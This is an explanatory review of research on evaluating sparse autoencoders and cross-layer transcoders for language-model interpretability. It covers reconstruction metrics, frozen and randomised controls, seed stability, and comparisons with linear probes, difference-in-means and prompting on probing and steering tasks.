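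Reducing absorption can slightly lower explained variance, the usual score. Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, replaced random tokens in the training text with "..." so that words would co-occur less predictably. They used Matryoshka SAEs on the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, with an L0 of 20. As the share of replaced tokens rose from zero to half, the absorption score improved from 86.1 to 89.6 (higher means less absorption), while explained variance fell from 72.2% to 69.5%. A team choosing among these SAEs by explained variance would have picked the one with the most absorption. The experiment also shows that Matryoshka training alone leaves some absorption.

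### Counting recovered features

Researchers can count how many true features an SAE has found in artificial data, but not in a real language model, because nobody has a list of the model's features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation by adding up about 20 of them. They gave every SAE the correct values for this data, 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20. They measured recovery by the cosine of the angle between each true direction and the most similar latent (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones).

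In a version of the data where all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, a variant that limits the number of active latents per batch of tokens instead of per token, explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features at a cosine similarity above 0.8. JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs did about as badly.

The other version was closer to real text, with a few common features and many rare ones. All four architectures explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7 to 9%, almost all of them among the most common.

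So few features can account for so much variance because feature frequencies vary widely. The most common features were active in about one sample in 16 and the rarest in one in 316,000. With the distribution that Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activity, and the most common 43% account for about 99%. An SAE can therefore explain much of the variance and still lack nine features in ten. This may not matter for describing typical text, but someone looking for a rare and dangerous behaviour needs the rare features.

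The test is more crowded than the real activations Korznikov and colleagues used. It has one active feature for every five dimensions, while Gemma 2 2B, at their L0 of 160, has one active latent for every 14. Even so, TopK's near-perfect result with equally common features shows that the data contained enough information to find them. In that version, at least, the other three architectures failed because of how they train. Korznikov and colleagues also point out that their artificial features are independent, which should make them easier to separate than real ones.

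Explained variance was a better guide when the same four architectures were tested on SynthSAEBench, an artificial benchmark with correlated features. At a given L0, it ranked them in nearly the same order as feature recovery did. But it was a poor guide across different settings. TopK with an L0 of 20 and BatchTopK with an L0 of 100 explained almost the same share of variance (0.897 and 0.891), but the average cosine between true features and their closest latents was 0.644 for the first and 0.489 for the second. Explained variance seems usable for comparing similar SAEs, but much less so as a fixed threshold for quality.

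### Choosing the wrong L0 or the wrong scale

These SAEs had the correct L0. The builder of a real suite has to guess it, and *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) argues that an incorrect L0 leads to incorrect features. The Italian recipe shows one way this can happen. If TopK allows only one active latent, the latents on the axes leave a squared error of 9 and the composed latent leaves none. If TopK allows two, the composed latent loses this advantage. So when L0 is too low, the wrong dictionary can have the lower reconstruction error, and a fair comparison at fixed L0 would select it.

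The absorption scores fit this. In Narayanaswamy and colleagues' SAEs without token replacement, the score on Pythia rose from 86.1 at an L0 of 20 to 97.4 at 160. Gemma Scope 2's recommended L0 range of 30 to 60 is near the low end of that scale, but the models and dictionaries differ too much to apply these scores to Gemma Scope 2.

Reconstruction error also depends on the scale of the activations. Xiao and Wilson (2026), in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, studied a network's last step, which turns its internal activity into a score for each possible output. If this step multiplies one direction by 100 and another by 1, an error along the first adds 10,000 times as much squared error to the scores as an equal error along the second. An SAE trained on the output scores will concentrate on the first direction.

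Xiao and Wilson trained SAEs on the same artificial data with and without this scaling, so both versions contained the same information. When they generated the features before the scaling, the average cosine with the true features was 0.506 for SAEs trained on the scaled data and 0.913 for those trained with the scaling removed. When they generated the features in the scaled space, removing the scaling lowered recovery from 0.836 to 0.482. The best scale is the one in which the features originated, which a builder cannot observe in a real model. The released suites are trained on internal activations rather than output scores, so these figures don't apply to them directly, but their squared error depends on scale in the same way.

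### What the frozen controls show

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues replaced the missing list of features with controls. They trained ordinary SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, and next to each one they trained three handicapped versions on the same data:

- The frozen decoder keeps its random initial directions throughout training. Only the encoder and the thresholds learn.
- The soft-frozen decoder can adjust its directions, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
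- The frozen encoder keeps its random initial patterns, so chance largely determines which texts activate each latent. The decoder and the thresholds learn.

If a test measures whether an SAE has learned real features, a trained SAE should score much higher than the controls. Korznikov and colleagues report in their abstract that the controls match trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72). The interpretability and editing scores come from the soft-frozen decoder and the probing score from the frozen decoder, so no single control achieved all three.

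This table gives the results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with an L0 of 160. The interpretability score is automated and based on 100 text sequences per latent. Probing measures how well the single best latent predicts a concept such as sentiment. Editing measures whether changing latents can alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others.

| | Ordinary SAE | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
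|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.852 | 0.785 | 0.570 | 0.475 |
| Interpretability | 0.90 | 0.88 | Not stated | About 30% of latents above 0.7 |
| Probing, best latent | 0.721 | 0.659 | 0.692 | 0.638 |
| Probing, best five latents | 0.849 | 0.723 | 0.797 | 0.731 |
| Editing | 0.720 | 0.728 | 0.554 | 0.641 |

The soft-frozen decoder has the most striking scores, but it is not random. Take a starting direction $d_0$ and a real feature $t$ perpendicular to it, both of length 1. The direction

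$$d = 0.8\,d_0 + 0.6\,t$$

also has length 1. Its cosine with $d_0$ is 0.8, so the rule permits it, and its cosine with $t$ is 0.6. Two random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The control therefore has room to learn a great deal. It also has 73,728 latents to choose from, and the one that happens to start closest to a given feature, at a cosine of about 0.09, can reach about 0.67.

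Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of some latent being able to point exactly at a given feature is below $10^{-315}$. But a latent can be useful without perfect alignment. This control also leaves the encoder, which determines which texts activate a latent, entirely free to learn. High interpretability is much less surprising given that it depends on the encoder.

They also tried tighter limits. With a minimum cosine of 0.95, a latent can reach a cosine of only 0.31 with a perpendicular feature. Editing still scored 0.681, compared with 0.728 at the looser limit, and probing fell only from 0.659 to 0.637. That supports their view that these scores respond weakly to the quality of the directions. But with no freedom, editing dropped to about 0.56. A small component in a useful direction therefore seems to help editing a lot, which is different from random directions being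 enough.

The fully frozen controls are better evidence, provided we compare them with the score a useless method would get, which is 0.5 for probing. The frozen encoder keeps about 62% of the ordinary SAE's margin over 0.5, and the frozen decoder keeps 87%. Among tens of thousands of latents, one will often track a concept by chance. A probing score of 0.7 from a single selected latent is therefore weak evidence that the SAE learned the concept during training.

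The editing score needs a similar correction. It averages success at changing the target fact and success at leaving other facts alone. An edit that did nothing would get 0 on the first and 1 on the second, for a score of about 0.5. The frozen decoder's 0.554 is therefore only slightly better than no edit, and well below the ordinary SAE's 0.720. At layer 16 of Llama 3 8B, the test can hardly distinguish a working SAE from a broken one. Nearly all scores there fell between 0.48 and 0.54. One frozen decoder explained none of the variance and scored exactly at chance on probing, but still scored 0.485 on editing, against 0.527 for the ordinary SAE.

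The ordinary SAEs significantly beat the frozen versions on explained variance in all 30 comparisons, each with three random seeds per version. For probing and editing together, they did so in 41 of 60. It is therefore too strong to say that the fully frozen controls "match" ordinary SAEs, although the gaps are smaller than one would expect if the tests measured feature learning well.

Korznikov and colleagues add that TopK's advantage on artificial data disappears on real activations, because frozen versions of TopK are competitive too. The scores alone don't support this, because tests that can't be used to determine whether an SAE has recovered features can't be used to conclude that TopK has failed to recover them. In their general conclusion, they are more careful and describe the findings as a critique of evaluation methods and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

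Another reason to be wary of reconstruction as a sign of finished work is that an SAE stopped early in training can already have most of its final score. In the same study, a JumpReLU SAE reached an explained variance of 0.80 after 5% of its training, when most of its directions had barely moved from their random starting points, and finished at 0.86. The researchers show the directions only for the first tenth of training, so it is unclear how far they moved in the end.

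### Latents from a model that has learned nothing

Another control randomises the language model instead of the SAE. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced their weights with random numbers of the same average size and spread, which left the models unable to predict text. They then trained TopK SAEs on the activations and computed automated interpretability scores for 100 latents from each SAE.

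In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, and reconstruction measures were often similar. The method could still produce low scores. The interpretability score fell close to chance when the researchers fed the trained model random noise in place of its token vectors, and in the smallest models the randomised versions scored lower than the trained ones.

A likely reason is that a random network still preserves information about the words it receives. The same token enters as the same vector each time, and random layers scramble this vector without erasing it. An SAE can then learn a latent for "Tuesday", which "fires on the word Tuesday" explains perfectly. Heap and colleagues checked this by measuring how widely each latent's activity spread over different tokens. In trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as expected if those layers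 represent more abstract concepts. In randomised models, latents stayed tied to one or a few tokens.

So the two kinds of model differ measurably, but the average interpretability score does not capture the difference. Latents that are easy to describe score higher, and the easiest to describe may involve no computation by the model. In a forum thread, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, a commenter relays replies from several interpretability researchers. They accepted the result but thought it was partly due to the method of generating and scoring explanations, which would be a fault of the score and not necessarily of SAEs.

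Tests with known answers can do better here. Heap and colleagues cite work by Karvonen and others on transformers trained on board games. In chess, the positions of the pieces give researchers known facts to look for, and SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. Delta loss can't be used this way, because a randomised model predicts so badly that making its predictions worse means little.

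### Different seeds, different latents

If SAEs found the features that a model uses, training the same SAE twice should give the same latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. They paired the latents of the two SAEs to maximize overall similarity, and counted a pair as shared if its cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both encoder and decoder.

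On one MLP of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, the two SAEs had 32,768 latents each and shared 42% of them. On Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents, they shared 30%. When the researchers trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in any one of them appeared in none of the other eight. Longer training increased the overlap, while greater width and a higher L0 reduced it. Older SAEs with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs did, which counts against TopK despite its success on artificial data.

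Some of the unshared latents are interpretable. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865 out of 1. A suite trained from one seed will therefore contain many unshared latents and lack others that are just as easy to interpret. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE usefully divides up the activations but does not give a complete list of what the model uses.

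Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) later got less alarming results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, for which they trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a latent had a close match in about 75% of the other SAEs. This figure is probably higher partly because the dictionary and model were smaller. The researchers also compared only decoder directions. Most latents recurred either in nearly every SAE or in almost none, and the second group was smaller.

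Removing stable latents did much more damage to reconstruction and to the model's predictions than removing unstable ones. This was true even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable latents for every stable one, to allow for the fact that unstable latents fire less often. Unstable latents tended to respond to surface details. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of their explanations but in only 11.3% of those for stable latents.

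They also found that unstable latents from different seeds occupy much the same region of activation space but divide it differently. In the recipe example, one SAE might describe the plane with its two axes and another with two slanted directions. Both would capture everything in the plane, but their individual latents wouldn't match. Either SAE will do for measuring how much of an activation lies in that region, but the choice matters to someone who wants to label a single latent and steer with it.

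Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from several SAEs, kept those that recurred most often, and briefly trained a new SAE initialized with them. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE and had more stable latents. Suite builders using this method would have to train several SAEs for each one they include.

In existing suites, a shared seed can affect comparisons between layers. Paulo and Belrose learned from the DeepMind team that every SAE in the first Gemma Scope started from the same seed. If two of these SAEs contain matching latents, the shared seed may partly explain the match.

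### Replacing the model's MLPs

Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) can be tested more directly, because they are meant to replace part of the model's computation. The CLT for an 18-layer model matched that model's most likely next token on half of the test prompts. To exclude trivial cases, Ameisen and colleagues used only tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so the figure is not an estimate for ordinary text, where many tokens are easy to predict.

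Replacing every MLP also puts a CLT in harsher conditions than training, when it reads activations from the original model. After the replacement, later layers receive activations that contain the CLT's earlier errors. These errors build up, so the final error can be large even if the reconstruction error at each layer is low.

More recently, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured a replacement score for CLTs on Qwen3-8B-Base in *Cross-Layer TopK*. This score is the share of influence on the output that travels from the prompt through latents alone, bypassing the error terms that researchers add to correct for imperfect reconstruction. Across 100 prompts, their best CLT scored 0.617, so nearly two fifths of the influence still passed through error terms, which nobody can interpret.

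| | Active latents per token | FVU | Latents that never fired recently | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK across all layers | 360 | 27.1% | 3.2% | 0.617 |
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 41.2% | 0.589 |
| TopK within each layer | 360 | 27.6% | 3.0% | 0.577 |
| BatchTopK across all layers | 289 | 29.0% | Not stated | 0.578 |

JumpReLU has the worst FVU in the table but the second-best replacement score. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to its larger number of active latents, which give influence more paths to travel along. A team choosing among these CLTs for circuit tracing might well be wrong to rank JumpReLU last because of its FVU.

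Even perfect reconstruction wouldn't show that a CLT works the way the model does. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a small artificial network whose workings are known exactly. The network computes a logical function in two steps, with the second layer using the first layer's results. The CLT trained on it gave the right outputs but computed them directly from the inputs in one step. A researcher who read the circuit off the CLT would wrongly conclude that the network has only one step.

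The design of CLTs encourages this. A latent that is already active in an early layer can write to all later layers with little added penalty, while a new latent in a later layer adds to L0. Zhuo and colleagues saw a related pattern in Qwen3-8B-Base. When their CLT could distribute 360 active latents freely over 36 layers, it used about 14 in layer 16 and fewer than one in the last layer. It rebuilt the last layer's output partly from earlier latents. This may not be an error, since a concept can persist through many layers and CLTs are meant to avoid duplicates. But the reconstruction alone doesn't show whether a concept persisted or the CLT skipped a step in the model's computation.

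Intervening on the original model can help show whether it shares a mechanism with the circuit. Ameisen and colleagues changed the model's activations along the direction of a latent and checked whether later latents and the output responded as the circuit predicted. Most results broadly matched the predictions, with some deviations. Such agreement is better evidence of a shared mechanism than any reconstruction score, but it covers only the tested circuits.

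### Which defects the usual numbers reveal

L0, FVU, delta loss and interpretability scores are good for detecting SAEs that have failed to train, but much less useful for judging whether a well-trained SAE has found the right features. The table lists the main defects and a check for each that could be included in an acceptance test.

| Defect | Effect on the usual numbers | A more direct check |
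|---|---|---|
| Failed training | High FVU and delta loss, many dead latents | None needed |
| Random decoder directions | FVU about three to four times as high in the Gemma 2 2B test | Frozen controls |
| Composed or absorbed features | None, or a slight improvement | Known concepts, such as the first letters of words |
| Rare features missing | Small | Artificial data, or a list of rare concepts to look for |
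| Latents that only track single tokens | High interpretability scores | Spread of activity over tokens, compared with a randomised model |
| Latents that depend on the seed | Not visible in a single SAE | A second SAE with another seed |
| CLT skips a step of the computation | None | Interventions on the original model |

Several of these checks are practical if a team limits them to a few layers. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one A100 GPU for each SAE, so three frozen controls and a second seed would take about two days of GPU time per layer. They recommend evaluating the gap between an SAE and its controls separately for each metric, without combining the results into a single pass or fail. A team would still have to decide how large a gap to require on each metric, because these experiments don't establish thresholds.

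## Comparisons with simpler methods on measured tasks

Another way to judge a suite is to compare it with simpler methods on a downstream task, which is one that can be stated without mentioning interpretability, such as detecting harmful requests. The task comes with its own labels or ratings, so the comparison doesn't require a list of the model's true features. Researchers have mostly used probing, which means predicting something about a text from the model's activations, and steering, which means changing the model's behaviour by adding or removing a direction in its activations.

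### Probing on 113 datasets

The standard probing tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labeled activations. An SAE probe is the same kind of classifier, but its inputs are the strengths of a few latents instead of the full activation. If those latents stand for meaningful concepts, an SAE probe should be less likely to learn accidental patterns, especially when labels are few or faulty.

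*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compared probes on sparse autoencoder latents with probes on raw activations across 113 binary classification datasets. It used Gemma Scope on Gemma 2 9B and repeated the core tests with Llama Scope on Llama 3.1 8B. The tasks ranged from easy ones, such as spotting the phrase "living room", to subtle ones, such as guessing whether a headline ran on the front page. For each dataset, the researchers ranked latents by how much their activations differed between positive and negative training examples, kept the top 16 or 128, and fitted a logistic regression to them. The baselines were five standard methods applied to the raw activations, ranging from logistic regression to a small neural network. All Gemma probes used layer 20, which the researchers chose because the baselines did best there, and this may slightly favour the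 baselines.

Each probe's score is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

With this many datasets, some SAE probe will beat the baselines somewhere by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore simulated a practitioner who picks the method with the highest AUC on validation data and then applies it to test data. They did this once with only the baselines and once with SAE probes added. Adding SAE probes improves the result only if their advantage on validation data carries over to test data. For example, if the best baseline scores 0.90 on validation data and 0.89 on test data, and an SAE probe scores 0.91 and 0.87, the practitioner picks the SAE probe and gets a test AUC 0.02 lower than with the baseline.

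With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. That was no great surprise, since an SAE discards some information and a linear probe with enough data has little need of help. The researchers then made the tasks harder in four ways:

- They cut the training data to as few as two examples.
- They varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%.
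- They flipped up to half of the training labels.
- On eight datasets, they changed the test examples, for instance by translating them or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters.

For scarce and unbalanced data, adding SAE probes did not meaningfully improve results at any setting, although the practitioner picked them for up to 40 datasets. For flipped labels and changed test examples, validation results predict test results poorly, so the test was a direct comparison between one SAE probe and logistic regression, which did better on average in both cases.

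The "living room" task shows that an SAE probe can fail when the test examples change. One latent detected the phrase with an AUC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the test sentences into French. The latent didn't fire on the French phrase at all, but its automatic description, "mentions of living rooms", doesn't indicate this limit.

Researchers at Anthropic had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that used each latent's highest strength anywhere in the text, not just at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 datasets, the share on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. The share fell to 8.7% when they also gave the baselines the whole text, using a probe that learns which tokens to attend to, so much of the apparent advantage had come from text that the baselines lacked.

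Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, reviewed 138 studies and found the same issue behind at least one result favourable to SAEs, which compared SAE classifiers only with last-token probes. They add that the baseline may not fully explain the disagreement, since the studies also differ in models, data and classifiers.

SAEs did better at exposing faults in the data. In a well-known collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or not, one latent seemed to fire on ungrammatical text but often didn't match the labels. Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models vote on 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority vote differed from the label on 25%. Logistic regression also exposed mislabelled sentences, but the single latent was considerably more accurate on them. In another dataset, a latent for punctuation revealed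 that AI-written text was more likely to end in a full stop. The researchers could also find this with logistic regression by running it over 2.8 million tokens of other text and looking at where it responded most.

### Detecting harmful intent

In March 2025, the Google DeepMind team that had built Gemma Scope published a similar result on a task useful for safety. In *Negative results for sparse autoencoders on downstream tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) tried to detect whether a user of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B was making a harmful request. They labelled each prompt by the request alone, regardless of whether the model refused it. They trained probes on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources, which included harmful requests disguised in ways absent from the training data and innocent requests that looked harmful.

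A linear probe scored an AUC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. The best single latent did worse on both. Probes with five or more latents were nearly perfect on familiar prompts but did worse on unfamiliar ones. The team had expected the opposite, because it thought a linear probe would have more room to learn accidental patterns.

The chat SAEs in the first Gemma Scope had not been trained on real conversations, so the team wondered whether the single-latent probes did worse than the linear probe because the SAEs lacked concepts that matter mostly in conversation. The team continued training these SAEs on the model's real answers to users. This clearly improved the single-latent probes, which came close to the linear probe in some cases but didn't close the gap. Training new SAEs on chat data from scratch gave much the same result.

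A further test measured the effect of the SAE separately from the effect of using only a few latents. The researchers trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations, so the probe could use everything the SAE had preserved. This probe scored about 0.001 lower than a probe on the real activations on the training prompts, but 0.048 lower on the unfamiliar prompts, or 0.039 lower after the extra chat training. The SAEs had therefore lost some of the information that helps a probe generalise.

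As in Kantamneni and colleagues' study, the latents were good at exposing problems in the data. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless training prompts responded to question marks, because only the harmless prompts included questions. The team removed this and other formatting differences before comparing the methods. The cleaning also helped the linear probe, so the probe's score partly reflects what the team found using the SAEs.

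The team then lowered the priority of SAE research. It said the probing results alone would not have been enough for this decision, and pointed to other groups' failures with probing, steering and unlearning (making a model forget a subject). It judged SAEs and related methods "not likely to be a gamechanger any time soon". It still expected them to be useful in some situations, especially for investigating puzzling behaviour, and said it was not committing to giving them up. Nine months later, members of the team released Gemma Scope 2.

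### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for detecting a concept and steering towards it. Wu and colleagues took 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B, from Neuronpedia's automatic descriptions of Gemma Scope latents. A language model generated texts containing each concept. The supervised methods received 144 training examples per concept, which together cost less than one cent at the prices the paper reports.

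The simplest of these methods is difference-in-means. It averages the activations on texts with the concept, averages those on texts without it, and subtracts:

$$w=\text{mean}(h^{+})-\text{mean}(h^{-}).$$

The resulting direction $w$ works as a detector, through its dot product with a new activation, and as something to add when steering.

A language model scored steering by rating each answer 0, 1 or 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the user's instruction, and was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. An answer with ratings of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and one with 2, 2 and 0 scores 0, so a method gets no credit for fluent answers that ignore the concept or for gibberish that includes it.

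The table gives averages over the four layers. LoRA adjusts the model by adding small matrices. ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues' own method, learns one direction for both tasks.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA finetuning | Not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
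| SAE, latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | Not applicable |

Prompting was by far the best way to steer, and it requires only a written instruction. Difference-in-means beat the SAE on both tasks, though on steering it won on only 59% of concepts, counting each tie as half a win.

The first SAE row partly measures the quality of the descriptions. If Neuronpedia's description of a latent is wrong, a method that learns from examples can still learn the described concept, but the latent will appear to fail. Using the training examples to choose latents raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917. Wu and colleagues accept that poor descriptions explain at least part of the SAEs' weak results. Still, a classifier that only counts words scored 0.914, so a good detection score here doesn't require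 much understanding of the text.

Better detection did not bring better steering. Using the training examples to choose latents slightly lowered the steering score, and linear probes, among the best detectors, steered even worse than SAEs. A direction that detects a concept well may have little influence on what the model writes next.

### Choosing latents that steer

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, used this difference to choose latents. They found the tokens that a latent's decoder direction most promotes, then strengthened the latent on a neutral prompt ("In my experience,") and measured how far the most promoted token rose in the model's predictions. This "output score" needs only one run of the model and no labels. The score was close to zero for most latents in early layers and higher in late layers. Strengthening a layer 8 latent that fires on the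 word "primary" had no useful effect, and at high strength the model repeated "school". Strengthening a layer 22 latent that promotes "hair" made the model mention hair in a fluent sentence.

This table compares the new scores with those from AxBench for the chat version of Gemma 2 9B.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
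| Difference-in-means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE, Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, Arad and colleagues, all latents | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, Arad and colleagues, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a twofold to threefold improvement. Some of it does not come from choosing latents, since their scores without any filter were already higher than Wu and colleagues' scores, especially at layer 31. The filter itself improved steering by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. It also removes the concepts whose latents steer badly, while the scores for the other methods cover all 500 concepts. In a wider sample of latents, even a threshold ten times lower excluded about 60% of them. The suite may well have no suitable latent for the particular concept someone wants to steer towards.

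In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced the descriptions instead. They took posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own posts by topic, and looked for latents that fired on posts with a given tag and rarely on others. For each forum, they kept the best matches between a latent and a tag (such as "baseball"), up to 50, and tuned the steering strength separately for each match. On several forums, Gemma Scope latents then steered about as well as the LoRA reference from AxBench.

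Prompting remained better, and it also improved with the new labels, perhaps because they were simpler. The LoRA reference also came from AxBench's original concepts, so the two methods were not compared on the same test. Still, the experiment shows that Gemma Scope has latents that steer much better than AxBench suggested, and that Neuronpedia's descriptions are a poor way to find them. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering "controlled damage" to the model and expect it to be less useful in products than in research, where it can confirm what a latent does.

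*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the latents most correlated with a behaviour are often not the best ones to steer with. Latents whose directions resemble that of a probe for the behaviour can work about as well, which suggests steering with several latents that share a concept. But a team with such a probe already has one of the simpler methods.

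*Look Before You Steer* (2026) tries to predict from a latent's geometry how strongly a researcher must push it to get an effect. After the study discarded latents with almost no influence on the output, 46% of the rest at layer 36 of a 9B model still did not respond enough within the range of strengths tested, compared with 2.7% at layer 20. Latents in late layers therefore do not always steer easily, even though Arad and colleagues found higher output scores there.

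Simpler methods also did much better in a test of steering the language in which Llama 3.1 8B answers. Lamsiyah and colleagues report a score of 84.5 for difference-in-means on raw activations and 42.3 for the same method on SAE latents. They warn that the two used different layers and selection procedures, so the gap can't be attributed to the SAE alone.

### Whether better reconstruction carries over

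Suite builders can't change how strong a competitor prompting is, but they can try to build better SAEs. If the usual metrics track usefulness, improving them should also improve task performance. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this for probing with eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, all trained on the same layer of Gemma 2 2B. Most of the designs were meant to improve reconstruction at a given L0. Probes using newer designs performed slightly better under standard conditions, but the trend was not statistically significant and was much smaller than the spread of the results.

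*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) made a broader comparison of more than 200 SAEs on eight measures. These were reconstruction, interpretability, absorption, probing, editing single facts, unlearning and two tests that switch latents off. The first of these two tests, spurious correlation removal, starts with a classifier that has wrongly learned to use gender to predict someone's profession, and checks whether switching off a few latents corrects it. The second, targeted probe perturbation, checks whether switching off the latents for one category leaves classifiers for other categories unharmed.

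Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight measures at typical L0 values, even though they reconstructed activations less well than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs. Greater width generally improved reconstruction and interpretability scores, but it made absorption worse and, for most designs though not Matryoshka, made the gender correction less effective. The original ReLU design reconstructed worst and also did worst on several other measures, so reconstruction was still a partial guide. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that a good tradeoff between sparsity and reconstruction is necessary but not sufficient.

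In probing, SAEs beat a weak baseline that used a few raw entries of the activation and scored 0.65. But Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that other methods outperform SAEs on several tasks. In the fact-editing test, for instance, a supervised method reached 0.87, while *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) later reported 0.706 for one Gemma Scope SAE.

Chanin also found that some of these measures are unreliable. On both tests that switch latents off, some SAEs scored worse as training went on. On artificial data with known features, an SAE with exactly the right features scored below 11 of 35 trained ones on the gender-style correction test. Chanin recommends dropping both tests, which would remove two of the five measures on which Matryoshka SAEs had come first.

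The most reliable task in the audit was probing on Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets, which the benchmark's developers have since added to it. With a single latent, a difference of 0.004 between two SAEs is large enough to trust on this task, compared with 0.035 on the original five-dataset probing test. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) describes a new type of SAE that beat every available baseline SAE, including Gemma Scope's, on the five datasets but improved only marginally on the 113.

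Even the better probing test has trouble separating similar SAEs. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE from three random seeds each. Only 7 of 34 measures reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those measured reconstruction. On many of the others, a different variant scored best for each seed. Builders who want a measure that responds clearly to small improvements will therefore be drawn back to reconstruction, the measure least tied to any task.

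None of these comparisons with simpler methods used Gemma Scope 2 or Qwen-Scope. The toxicity classifier in the Qwen-Scope report comes from the suite's own developers and doesn't repeat the 113-dataset test. There is some evidence on two of the changes in Gemma Scope 2. Kantamneni and colleagues included Matryoshka SAEs in their comparison of designs and found no significant gain in probing, while Smith and colleagues found that chat training narrowed the gap on harmful intent without closing it. Combining both changes on larger models might still help the newer suite do better, but that would need to be tested. For now, linear probes perform better for classification, and the best SAE steering scores are roughly half those of prompting.

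### The dispute between Marks and Nanda

In reply to the DeepMind post, Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, argued that probing with a few latents doesn't test whether SAEs decompose activations well. Even a perfect SAE, with a clear latent for every concept and nothing missing, might not give probes that generalise better than linear probes. In his view, the experiment tests the hypothesis that classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, which could be false however good the SAE is.

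Suppose the model judges harmful intent by adding up ten independent concepts of equal importance, and an SAE has a perfect latent for each. A probe limited to five latents can account for only half of the variation in that judgement, while a linear probe can learn the whole sum. The SAE probe would do worse even though the SAE had found every concept, so doing worse than a linear probe is weak evidence about the quality of a decomposition. Smith and colleagues partly conceded this in their post, saying they had become less sure that even an optimal SAE should beat linear probes on unfamiliar data.

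Marks's argument doesn't apply to the test on reconstructed activations, though. The probe in that test could use the whole reconstruction, so the limit on the number of latents didn't affect it. It still lost 0.048, which does count against those particular SAEs.

Marks also argued that strong results from a simple baseline should often lower people's opinion of interpretability in general. If an ordinary classifier solves a problem and nobody looks inside it to learn how, the problem didn't need interpretability. He counts most linear probes as baselines of this sort. This conclusion is harsher for the field than for SAEs, but it applies only to the tasks researchers have tried. Marks thought they had often chosen tasks where interpretability was unlikely to help.

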